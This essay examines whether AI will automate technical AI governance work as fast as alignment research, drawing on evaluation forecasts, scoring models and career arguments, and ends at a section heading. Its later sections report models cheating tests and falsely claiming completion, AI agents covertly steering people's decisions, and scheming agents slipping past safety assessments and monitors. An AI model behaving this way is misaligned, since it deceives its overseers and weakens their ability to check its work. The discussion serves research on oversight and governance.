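# How far AI can automate technical AI governance: evaluations, compute accounting, standards and verification

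## The governance tasks at issue and the claim that AI will take them over

Technical AI governance is the measurement, testing and specification that AI rules depend on. A law may require companies to test a powerful model before they release it, but somebody then has to design the test, run it and interpret the result. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI", where governance means the processes through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. Lobbying, lawmaking and diplomacy fall outside the technical part, though most of its tasks come from them.

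The field closest to technical AI governance is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Both fields need people who can program and follow machine learning, and some tasks are hard to assign to one or the other. Reuel and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. Alignment research tries to make a system safer directly, for example with a training method that makes a model less deceptive. Technical AI governance gives people the means to decide what to require of a system, or to find out whether the requirement has had any effect. An example is a test that a regulator can use to learn how often a model deceives.

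Their taxonomy is a grid. The columns are the parts of AI development that rules can target: data, compute (the chips and the calculations they perform), models, and deployment (real-world use). The rows are capacities, meaning things that a government, auditor or developer needs to be able to do.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models | Deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Find illegal or harmful material in training data | Tell AI training apart from other computing | Build reliable, affordable tests | Measure effects on users and society |
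| Access | Let outsiders study datasets without exposing private data | Give researchers enough computing power | Let third parties examine a model | Share records of use |
| Verification | Check what a model was trained on | Check where chips are and what they ran | Check a developer's claims about a model | Check that the audited model is the one in use |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Build hardware that resists tampering | Stop thieves copying a model | Detect attacks on a model in use |

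Two more capacities apply to all four columns. Operationalisation turns legal and ethical aims into technical requirements, and ecosystem monitoring tracks the whole industry, including its supply chains and likely next steps. The authors add that solving every problem in the catalogue would not solve AI governance, because some of the remaining problems, such as which countries get a say in international decisions, aren't technical.

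### Four families of work

The argument about automation mostly concerns four kinds of task from this grid: evaluations, compute and chip monitoring, standards, and the verification of agreements. They differ a good deal in their mix of code, analysis and meetings.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, evaluators might check before release whether a new model could copy itself onto other servers and obtain more computing power to run on. This would be a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm. Other standard examples are helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The results matter because a developer's policy or a law may set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its protections.

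METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job posting from a Berkeley nonprofit that tests leading models, describes evaluation work, much of which is coding. The evaluator connects the new model to a harness (the software that lets a model act as an agent during a test, with tools, memory and a loop), runs it on a set of tasks and fixes whatever breaks. This work also depends on ordinary cloud engineering, and METR (2026) advertised separately for someone to manage a system that runs many thousands of software containers at once.

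Evaluators then analyze the results. A model may fail a task because the task is beyond it or because the harness had a bug, and the evaluator has to read transcripts to find out which. A judge model, an AI model that scores another model's transcripts, can do part of this reading. Evaluators also spend time on elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability before concluding that it can't do something. Some studies also recruit people to measure uplift, which is how much better they perform a task with the model than without it.

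Evaluators spend the rest of their time writing and talking to people. METR wants staff who can choose informative graphs, write for both regulators and the public, keep several evaluations on schedule and deal with contacts at AI companies. Some of the results go into risk reports, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable.

Compute and chip monitoring is possible because training a large model takes a great deal of specialised hardware, which is relatively easy to count. A typical task is to determine whether a training run used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report their safety tests for models above this threshold. Measuring the computation behind a model and attributing it to the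 right model or company is called compute accounting. The measurement depends on what counts as part of a system's development, which *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, lists as an open question.

In such a week, the analyst might write software that reads the usage records cloud companies already keep and estimates whether a customer is training a model, running one or simulating the climate. A customer with something to hide can split the job across several accounts or add noise to the usage pattern, so the analyst also has to anticipate evasion. The analyst spends other days on hardware. US export rules of October 2022 limited which chips companies could sell to China. Nvidia's A800 met the limits but could still handle complex AI work, and it sold very well in China until the US government tightened the rules a year later.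 The analyst might work out which specifications would have caught the A800, or design a way to locate a chip after export, for instance from the time it takes to answer signals from trusted servers.

Setting compute thresholds requires meetings between technical experts and policymakers. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) describes how the experts propose several ways of counting compute, the policymakers see that one would catch too many models and explain that they want only a handful, and the experts redraw the plan. Neither group can finish alone, because the experts don't know the precise aim until the policymakers have seen what each option would do.

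A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body specifies how to do or test something. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", so somebody must write the protocols. The writers must decide how thorough a test must be, what a tester should do if the questions may have leaked into the model's training data, and how much of the result the provider must disclose.

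Standards writers spend relatively little of their time on code, apart from trying a draft test on real models to see whether two laboratories get the same answer. They spend more of it reading the law, comparing existing methods and finding wording that an engineer elsewhere could follow without asking the author. Committee work also takes up a lot of their time. Members comment on the draft, an editor proposes a reply to each comment, and the group argues about the ones on which members' interests or technical opinions differ. Technical knowledge has to enter at some point in this process. Bucknall recalls how policymakers took up watermarking, the hidden marking of AI-generated content, when it was uncertain whether any mark could survive a determined attempt to remove it.

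Verifying an agreement means checking that a company or country keeps a promise about AI when the other side doesn't trust it. Suppose two governments agree to forbid training runs above a certain size. Each wants proof that the other complies, but neither wants to hand over its models. In one proposal that Reuel and colleagues discuss, the developer keeps a record of the training and saves hashes of the model at intervals. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A computing cluster that both sides trust can then check whether the recorded training would have produced the model. Randomness in training makes an exact match difficult, and nobody has yet shown that the method works efficiently for the largest models.

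Many of these tools are still proposals, so people who do this work spend most of their week on design. They write a prototype, attack it as a cheat would, then estimate what the check would cost across a whole data centre. They often look to nuclear safeguards, the inspections and monitoring used to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. An AI agreement with inspections would bring similar duties, including site visits, disputes over odd readings, and long meetings about what an inspector may see.

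### Why people ask whether AI will do this work

The question comes from plans for alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues say a leading proposal is to let AI agents do an increasing share of that research as they improve, which they consider dangerous. The plan is attractive because making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce, as Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

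If the plan works, someone who starts alignment research now may be doing work that AI would soon have done anyway. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that people who would leave other problems for aligned AI to solve later should discount alignment research for the same reason. One natural response is to move into governance. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, written by a newcomer choosing a specialism, ranks ten fields by how likely AI is to automate them early and leans towards technical governance, evaluations and field building as "safer bets". Half of the ranking is based on feedback quality, meaning how quickly and reliably one can tell whether a piece of work is good.

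But the working weeks described above include plenty of code and analysis, which AI may also take over. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* lists risk evaluation and governance mechanisms, alongside alignment research, among the things that increasingly capable AI could help with. If AI helps with all of them equally and at the same time, the case for switching fields is much weaker.

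The order in which AI speeds up different kinds of research affects more than careers. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares two scenarios. In one, AI speeds up the building of more capable systems tenfold in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. In the other, safety research speeds up first and solves key problems before the solutions are urgently needed. The same worry applies to governance, because if testing and monitoring sped up two years after capabilities research, their results during those two years would describe models that developers had already replaced.

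### Three meanings of "as fast as"

So will AI automate governance work as fast as alignment research? People who disagree about this are sometimes answering different questions.

They may mean the date at which AI matches experts. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* sets a strict threshold: AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task a person could do remotely, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. In this sense, governance and alignment research are automated together if AI reaches expert level at both in the same month. It also matters which part of the work they mean. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes pipeline automation, where AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, where AI also chooses the questions, designs the work and interprets the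 results.

They may instead mean that AI will speed up progress in the field, which is the meaning that matters for whether oversight will keep up with the models. A field speeds up tenfold if it makes ten years' progress in one, and this doesn't require AI to replace anybody. Progress may also speed up less than labour does. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives a rough calculation for AI development: if software research drives two fifths of progress and limited computing power removes a quarter of the gain, tripling the speed of the researchers makes overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

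Or they may mean the value of an extra human hour, which is what someone choosing a career should care about. Human work can stay essential long after machines do most of the production. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, gives the example of farming, where yields would fall by well over 90% without machines but to zero without people. The newsletter distinguishes adequacy, when machines can first keep a sector going at all by themselves, from parity, when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people, and supremacy, when output would rise if the people left. An hour of human work can even become more valuable as automation advances. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that as AI makes research easier to carry out, good judgement about which research to do becomes more valuable.

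An invented example shows how much the three can differ. An alignment laboratory and a government agency each employ two people, who each work 1,000 hours a year. Each study at the laboratory takes 100 hours, as does each model assessment at the agency. The laboratory has an endless list of equally useful studies to do. The agency has to assess every new model, but developers release 25 a year and its staff have time for only 20.

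During the first year, AI takes over 90 of the 100 hours that each study or assessment requires, a tenfold speed-up in both places. At the laboratory, an extra human hour now produces a tenth of a study instead of a hundredth. At the agency, the 25 assessments need only 250 hours, which leaves the two employees 1,750 hours to spare, so an extra hour produces no additional assessments.

In the second year, AI matches experts at the remaining ten hours of work on each model, in the same month at the laboratory and the agency. The laboratory hands that work over to AI. The agency can't, because the law requires an official to do it. Developers are now releasing 400 models a year, so the agency's two people have 4,000 hours of work and only 2,000 hours between them to do it.

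| | Human hours per study | Human hours per assessment | What an extra hour adds at the laboratory | What an extra hour adds at the agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 1/100 of a study | 1/100 of an assessment |
| After one year | 10 | 10 | 1/10 of a study | Nothing |
| After two years | 0 | 10 | Nothing | 1/10 of an assessment |

After one year the speed-ups are equal, but the value of a human hour has fallen to zero at the agency and risen tenfold in the other place. After two years AI has reached expert level in both places, on the same date, yet the speed-ups differ and a human hour is now worth more at the agency. If either the legal requirement or the flood of new models is removed, an extra hour at the agency is still worth nothing at the end of the second year.

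## The view that these tasks will be automated as soon as alignment research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, expects AI to take over much of the work of building evaluations before it can automate AI research in general. He made this forecast in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), which urges researchers to start automating safety work with the models they already have.

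The forecast depends on the difference between pipeline automation and research automation. Pipelines develop at different speeds in different fields, because some fields already have detailed human procedures that an AI can follow. Research automation should look much the same in every field, and Hobbhahn describes its stages partly by how long an AI can work alone. An AI that can handle a well-defined project for 30 minutes still has mostly useless ideas. At four hours its ideas are sometimes useful, and at eight hours or more it can handle loosely defined projects and its ideas are fairly useful. At the final stage it works for months, makes almost all the decisions and has ideas as good as a leading researcher's.

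Evaluation building already has a pipeline to extend. In 2022 Anthropic showed that language models could write large sets of questions to test how a model tends to behave, and Hobbhahn says this is now the normal way to produce simple question-and-answer tests. He expects four further steps, illustrated here with tests of hacking:

1. AI builds complex settings in which a model has to act as an agent, instead of short questions. One setting might be a simulated office network with a security hole.
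2. People put more of their expertise into the pipeline, for example by training the AI further on good existing evaluations.
3. Agents build and improve tests around the clock from a general description, such as "can the model steal passwords?" People still do the threat modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm and so what to test for.
4. Agents do the threat modelling too, and might themselves identify password theft as a danger.

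Hobbhahn thinks specialised AI could maintain millions of good evaluations "at least one generation" of models before AI can automate AI research. He argues that building evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research and easier to specify formally. He bases this on his impression of the work, not on measurements. His impression is some evidence because he works at an evaluation organisation, and it can be checked by testing agents that build evaluations.

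The claim is also more convincing for some evaluations than for others. An AI can build a test of what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies to users, even if the model is more capable than the AI. Tests of ability are harder to build, because the AI may have to set tasks that it can't solve itself. Hobbhahn suggests that it could set tasks whose answers a program can check. He expects AI to take over research on evaluations, such as finding better elicitation methods, in much the same way as other AI research, and doesn't claim that this will happen sooner.

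Even so, this means AI would automate the building of evaluations before much of alignment research. Hobbhahn expects many projects in scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks people can't easily check, to be harder to automate than the typical project that makes AI more capable. He says the same of research that deliberately trains flawed models to study them. If he's right, someone who leaves scalable oversight to build evaluations is moving to work that AI will automate sooner.

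*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* likewise expects AI to run evaluations that regulations require. But Hobbhahn's forecast doesn't apply to all of technical governance. He says AI may speed up some things very little, including hardware and physical security, where a single improvement can take months or years. Chip monitoring and verifying agreements both involve hardware.

Research automation has advanced since 2025, when Hobbhahn doubted that models were good enough for it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three cases in which AI agents carried out alignment research at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, and stresses the need for tools to check whether the results are useful. To test whether evaluation work really has a head start over alignment research, researchers would have to give the same agents open-ended work in both fields. *Can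 AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) offers a suitable design, in which an agent takes on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. Researchers could use this design with papers on both evaluations and alignment.

### A scoring model of ten research areas

Hobbhahn forecast when AI will be able to do the work. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026), Jan Wehner instead estimated the order in which AI will speed up progress tenfold in ten areas of AI research. Five are safety areas: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment theory, scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations and AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI that may be working against its developers. The other five make AI more capable or cheaper to run.

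Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to automation, and took a weighted average. Here are the scores for three of the safety areas.

| Factor | What a high score means | Weight | Evaluations | AI control | Alignment theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task length | The work divides into short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 6.25 | 2.12 |
| Insight or engineering | Most of the work is routine engineering | 1.5 | 7.56 | 6.06 | 1.50 |
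| Data availability | AI can train on many papers and much open code | 0.2 | 4.12 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Feedback quality | Success is easy to recognise | 2.5 | 3.62 | 4.38 | 1.38 |
| Compute or labour | Labour holds up progress more than computing power does | 2.5 | 7.62 | 8.12 | 10.00 |
| Scheming risk | AI is unlikely to sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Company incentive | AI companies want to automate the work | 0.5 | 5.38 | 4.62 | 1.88 |
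| Weighted average | | | 5.93 | 5.78 | 4.04 |

The 5.93 for evaluations is a weighted average, the sum of the weighted scores (50.97) divided by the sum of the weights (8.6). Evaluations rank highest of the safety areas, ahead of interpretability (5.53) and scalable oversight (4.76). Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than evaluations, up to 7.35 for agent scaffolding, Wehner's term for work on harnesses. The exception is improvements to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, at 5.37.

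The scores are rough. Wehner spent about a week on the project. Before scoring each area, he skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about its daily work. He also asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for scores. His judgement counts for five eighths of each final score and the chatbots' for the rest. To estimate how much each area relies on new ideas, he had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate ten papers per area. The two decimal places come from averaging, and a gap of 0.15 between evaluations and AI control means very little.

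Wehner is also quite uncertain about the weights. Feedback quality is an obvious one to vary, because he says it is his strongest reason for thinking capabilities research will speed up first. Doubling its weight from 2.5 to 5 adds 9.05 to the total for evaluations and 10.95 to the total for AI control, but it also raises the sum of the weights to 11.1, so the weighted averages fall to about 5.41 for evaluations and 5.46 for AI control. AI control then ranks first among the safety areas, having overtaken evaluations once the weight passed about 4.2.

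Evaluations are vulnerable to this change because their feedback score is lower than that of every other safety area except alignment theory. They rank first because their tasks are short and the engineering is routine. For the feedback score, Wehner drew on Carlsmith, who distinguishes three kinds of research: work with a clear number to improve, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. Evaluations don't fit neatly into one of these groups, because running a test produces a number but judging whether the test was good is much harder.

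So it is unclear from the model whether evaluations or AI control will speed up first. The lead of evaluations over alignment theory is much more robust. Evaluations score higher on five of the seven factors and the same on scheming risk. Alignment theory is ahead only on compute or labour, and that one factor accounts for 72% of its total. When the weight on feedback is doubled, alignment theory falls to about 3.44 and scalable oversight to about 4.56, both still well behind evaluations. On Wehner's numbers, evaluations speed up at roughly the same time as the more experimental safety research and before the theory. He didn't score compute accounting, standards or the verification of agreements.

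Commenters challenged several parts of the model. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to its treatment of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against the people using it. He argued that AI may well not scheme, in which case alignment research might keep up with capabilities research. Wehner replied that he had already halved the weight of the scheming factor for this reason, and that removing it wouldn't change his conclusion. He's right about the averages, since safety would still score lower than capabilities, at 5.40 against 6.34. But evaluations would rise to 6.17, level with improvements to post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves.

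Shah also expects feedback in much of capabilities research to get slower. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, researchers will have to set a new version long tasks and wait for the results to find out whether it is better. Many areas of alignment research could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Shah makes exceptions for work on efficiency, where the model's ability stays the same, and pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. This difference in speed would help safety research as a whole, but probably not dangerous-capability evaluations, which also have to find out what a model can do on long tasks.

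Ben West proposed another factor that would favour evaluations, the importance of quantity over quality. Many mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are of little use, but AI control researchers can learn from many examples of an attacker planting a back door, even if the attacks would fool only amateurs. Wehner agreed and thought that evaluations also benefit a lot from quantity.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the model in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* assumes capabilities research needs little creativity. The capabilities areas it lists all belong to the current approach of building large language models, and a new approach might require more creativity. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant in that case. He also noted that evaluations were the one safety area he hadn't rated as more dependent on insight than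 capabilities research. Evaluations score higher for routine engineering than every capabilities area except data generation.

Poor feedback may also become less of an obstacle over time. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that researchers in many fields, including machine learning itself, have trouble verifying the value of their work, so the big AI companies will work hard to train automated researchers that can cope with this problem. If they succeed, governance work would benefit along with alignment research. Some work that matters for governance already has good feedback. *AI for AI safety*, also by Carlsmith, gives the example of forecasting, where outcomes can be used both to train an AI and to grade it. Wehner himself says that a general advance in AI might speed up all research areas at nearly the same time, which would make the order in which they are automated less important.

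### The consistency argument

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* discusses what people can conclude from such forecasts when choosing what to work on. It focuses on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People often told DiGiovanni that s-risk research makes less difference than alignment research. They said that if alignment succeeds, aligned AI can do the s-risk research, and if it fails, there's little hope of shaping the future anyway.

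DiGiovanni replies that the same reasoning applies to alignment research, since handing it over to AI is the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team and part of Anthropic's plan. He thinks two beliefs are fairly common among alignment researchers. One is that aligning models on tasks people can check isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to make their models useful. The other is that models that only make predictions, and don't act as agents, could help with the harder tasks at very little risk of an AI takeover. Anyone who holds both beliefs should expect AI to make a lot of human alignment work obsolete. One commenter answered that they already discount alignment research for this reason.

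The argument applies in the same way to somebody who wants to leave alignment research for technical governance because AI will soon do alignment research. But it depends on the premise that AI safe enough to use will be able to do the governance tasks well enough, and early enough, for governments and companies to act on the results. DiGiovanni's argument can't establish that premise. Hobbhahn and Wehner give some support for it for evaluations, but much less for the other governance tasks.

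Someone can also consistently apply different discounts to different fields. Suppose an hour of alignment research and an hour of evaluation work would be equally valuable if AI never took over either. If AI has an 80% chance of doing each kind of work in time, both hours lose 80% of their expected value, and there's no reason to switch. If the chance is 80% for alignment research but 60% for evaluations, the hour of evaluation work is worth twice as much. The same is true if the chances are 95% and 90%, so when automation is very likely in both fields, a small difference in probability can decide which one to choose.

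DiGiovanni still sees reasons for people to work on alignment. They need practice to recognise good work and to provide examples for training AI. They may also learn how hard the problem is, which would help them decide whether to argue against deploying some kinds of AI at all. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, the process needs sound human input at the start. He says several of these reasons apply to s-risk research too, and they seem to apply to evaluations as well. For example, someone who has tried to detect a dangerous capability knows better how far to trust a test that finds none. DiGiovanni thinks alignment research is probably more likely to make a difference than s-risk research, but that people exaggerate the gap.

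He makes an exception for reducing races between AI laboratories, which he thinks would be hard to delegate to AI. But he calls this a non-technical intervention, so the exception gives little reason to expect that people will keep doing technical governance work. An agreement to slow such a race could involve both technical and non-technical work. AI might design the method for checking each laboratory's training runs, but people would still have to persuade the laboratories to accept it.

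## The view that people will be needed longer for this work than for research

The newcomer's preference for governance in *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, comes partly from scoring each field out of five on feedback quality and on economic incentive, meaning how much AI companies would gain from automating the field. The author expects AI to automate the highest-scoring fields first.

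| Rank | Field | Feedback quality | Economic incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Scalable oversight | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | AI control | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Model organisms (deliberately flawed models) | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Evaluations | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | Technical governance | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | Field building | 1 | 2 |
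| 9 | Theoretical alignment | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | Agent foundations (the theory of what agents are) | 1 | 1 |

Technical governance gets a 3 for feedback because some of it, such as tracking chips, has very clear signs of success, but much of the rest succeeds only if regulators and companies adopt it. Companies have little incentive to automate this work because they would be helping others regulate them, though the author adds that a company might do it to gain control over the rules. The author thinks the hardest part of evaluations is designing them, since models aren't very good at coming up with new ideas. Companies still have a decent incentive to automate evaluations because they are running out of tests that their models don't already pass.

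The marks support leaving interpretability for governance, but not leaving alignment theory, which ranks below governance. Someone who only wanted to avoid automation would choose agent foundations. The low incentive to automate governance research may also matter less than it seems, because a company that builds a general AI researcher will have automated governance research without trying to. One commenter similarly argued that models already have the technical knowledge for each field and lack only a general ability to explore, so all the fields will be automated together once models acquire it. The author largely agreed, but expects models to learn some research skills, such as implementation and review, before others.

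### Two readings of evaluations

Evaluations rank sixth of ten here, but Wehner's scoring model ranked them first among the safety areas because their tasks are short and the engineering is routine. Both assessments rate the feedback on evaluations as poor and companies' incentive to automate them as fair. If Wehner's model kept only feedback and incentive, with the same weights, evaluations would score 3.91 and fall behind AI control at 4.42.

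The LessWrong author ignores routine engineering because the ranking assumes an AI that is already superhuman at coding and reasoning, which could do the engineering in every field. The author ranks fields by how soon such an AI could run the whole research process with few or no people, and that depends on the hardest remaining step, which for evaluations is design. Wehner asked when a field will speed up tenfold, which can happen while people still do the hardest step. They could both be right if evaluations are among the first fields to speed up and among the later ones to run without people.

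### Four categories of work

To find out how much of governance consists of such hard steps, it helps to sort the tasks. Africa, writing about alignment research in March 2026, names five properties that determine how quickly AI will automate a task:

- whether people can check the output cheaply
- whether the task is well specified
- how fast and tight the feedback is
- how much training data exists for that type of work
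- how many areas of knowledge the task combines.

These properties tend to go together, which gives four categories. Most of the examples below are Africa's, and those about chips and computing apply the same categories to governance.

| Category | Examples | Forecast in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Specified technical execution | Run an existing set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
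| B. Open-ended technical work in one domain | Design a test for a new capability; look for ways to fool a chip-location check | AI could do open-ended experimental work by mid-2027 if recent trends continue |
| C. Formalisation | Define deception precisely enough to test for it; say what a safety argument must show; decide which computation counts as training | Perhaps twice as fast with AI, but no great change within 18 months |
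| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Weigh all the evidence on whether a model is trustworthy; decide which threats matter most | Probably the last to be automated |

Suppose a regulator wants to test whether models are deceptive. Running the test is category A, but somebody first has to decide what counts as deception. The definition could cover any false statement a model makes, or only those it knows are false and intends someone to believe. AI can suggest 20 definitions in a minute, but choosing among them does badly on all five properties. There's no answer key, the specification is what's missing, a bad definition may go unnoticed for years, there are few past examples to learn from, and the choice draws on law and psychology as well as machine learning.

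Africa's evidence is weakest for the categories that matter most to this view. A and B have plenty of benchmarks, but Africa calls the quantitative evidence on C thin, and the case for D is mostly that nobody has claimed AI can do it. Africa also describes ways the forecast could fail suddenly. A new method for checking claims about alignment would make category C work more like category B. AI might also be able to replace research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, by searching through many options.

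So far, more recent figures fit the order of the categories. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI companies have disclosed about their own research and development. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model.

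### How honest AI could produce a wrong safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, give a different reason to keep people on the hardest tasks. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people align the next. Before developers deploy a new agent, they need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the new agent helps align its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues include risk reports in their definition of an overall safety assessment, so this alignment research produces a document that governance also depends on.

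The authors set sabotage aside and assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that they have clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem. Others are fuzzy, and experts may disagree about the answer.
2. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photo shows a bus. On others their judgement is systematically wrong, and the authors call these hard to supervise.
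3. Safety assessments depend on tasks that are hard to supervise. Nobody can safely let a dangerous AI loose to see what it does, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and have to judge what the results imply about real use.
4. Agents that learn from human approval learn to satisfy this flawed judgement. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
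5. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Here a mistake could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds it.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each test whether the next agent is scheming, which people initially think is 50% likely. A safe agent always passes each test, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case even a scheming agent passes every test. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

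Human research has the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, and they write far more papers than people can read carefully. Their mistakes may also look strange to a human reviewer. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. People may be unable to follow some arguments for the safety of a very capable AI. The obvious errors of models from spring 2026 suggest that the concern is reasonable. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

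The paper describes two possible remedies, both unfinished. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has unless they can judge the hard task. They could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, but current methods can't combine the easier judgements well when their uncertainties are correlated, as in the example of the ten papers.

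Jan Leike of Anthropic is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. But he says researchers have already found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. He also says that where AI lacks taste, it could try a great many ideas and replicate the most interesting results several times, and that decisions about taste take up a very small part of his field's time. Some later results support him on measurable problems. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

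Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the Security Institute's paper, replied to Leike that fuzzy judgement isn't a separate stage that people could keep for themselves. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. Checking all these choices is impractical, and replication doesn't help much if the same model makes the same mistake each time.

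### Cannot be automated, or should not be yet

These are reasons to think automation would be unsafe, not reasons to expect it to be slow. Hidden errors may even speed it up, because a company that sees nothing wrong with its agents' work has little reason to stop using them.

How slow safety assessments become depends on how reviewers respond to the danger. If they trust the ten papers as they would ten independent ones, they approve the next agent quickly and may be badly wrong. If they allow for the shared theory, their estimate stays at 9%, and they have to wait for another kind of evidence, which may have to come from people. Assessments would then take longer, even though AI could write one in an afternoon.

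Pistillo and colleagues treat the handover of AI development as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. Better models can disprove a claim that AI lacks the capability for a task, and companies can ignore a recommendation to withhold the authority. They have a strong motive to ignore it, because human steps delay the rest of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. Much of the review is already automated. The company's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

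Rules could keep some authority with people. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they will never delegate, for example whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* suggests that the line might belong just before AI takes over research from people. But a person who signs a decision may not really be making it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose giving decision-makers some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject.

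The two claims have different implications for the job security of someone choosing a career. If AI can't define a good test for deception, an employer who wants one has to hire a person. But if AI is able to do this work and the objection is that it shouldn't, the job exists only where a law or a cautious employer requires a person to do it. Commercial pressure could then eliminate the job even if the safety argument is still correct.

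### The same obstacles in alignment research

But nearly all of this evidence is about alignment research. Africa was sorting alignment tasks, and the Security Institute's paper is about automated alignment. If people have to keep defining concepts and weighing evidence, they'll have to do it in both fields, so the delay in automating that work gives nobody a reason to move from one field to the other. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also says in *Technical governance* that research in technical governance requires many of the same skills as AI safety research.

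Carlsmith thinks that difficulty evaluating AI's work will slow automation in many fields, but that some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than most work. One reason, which applies equally to governance, is that reviewers usually have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to do the work well, but may not have such evidence about an AI.

Anyone who claims that governance will need people for longer than alignment research has to show that it involves more formalisation and judgement, or that its feedback is worse. For some tasks the opposite seems true. Engineers can test a method of locating chips on a chip whose position they already know, and if the method fails they can usually fix it without a catastrophe. The last step of the Security Institute's argument, that mistakes come to light too late, doesn't apply to this task. It does apply to judging whether a model is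 dangerous, but alignment researchers face the same difficulty.

Governance does depend more than research on persuading other people. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that one of the most useful skills in this career is connecting technical and policy conversations. For policy work, 80,000 Hours rates political and bureaucratic skills as highly as technical ones. The LessWrong author's doubts about feedback in governance were also largely about persuasion, since a good proposal may fail because no regulator adopts it. This is a better reason to expect a lasting need for people, but it applies mainly to the least technical part of the work. It would offer little job security to someone who leaves interpretability to write evaluation software all day.

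## The view that automation divides each task and moves the bottleneck

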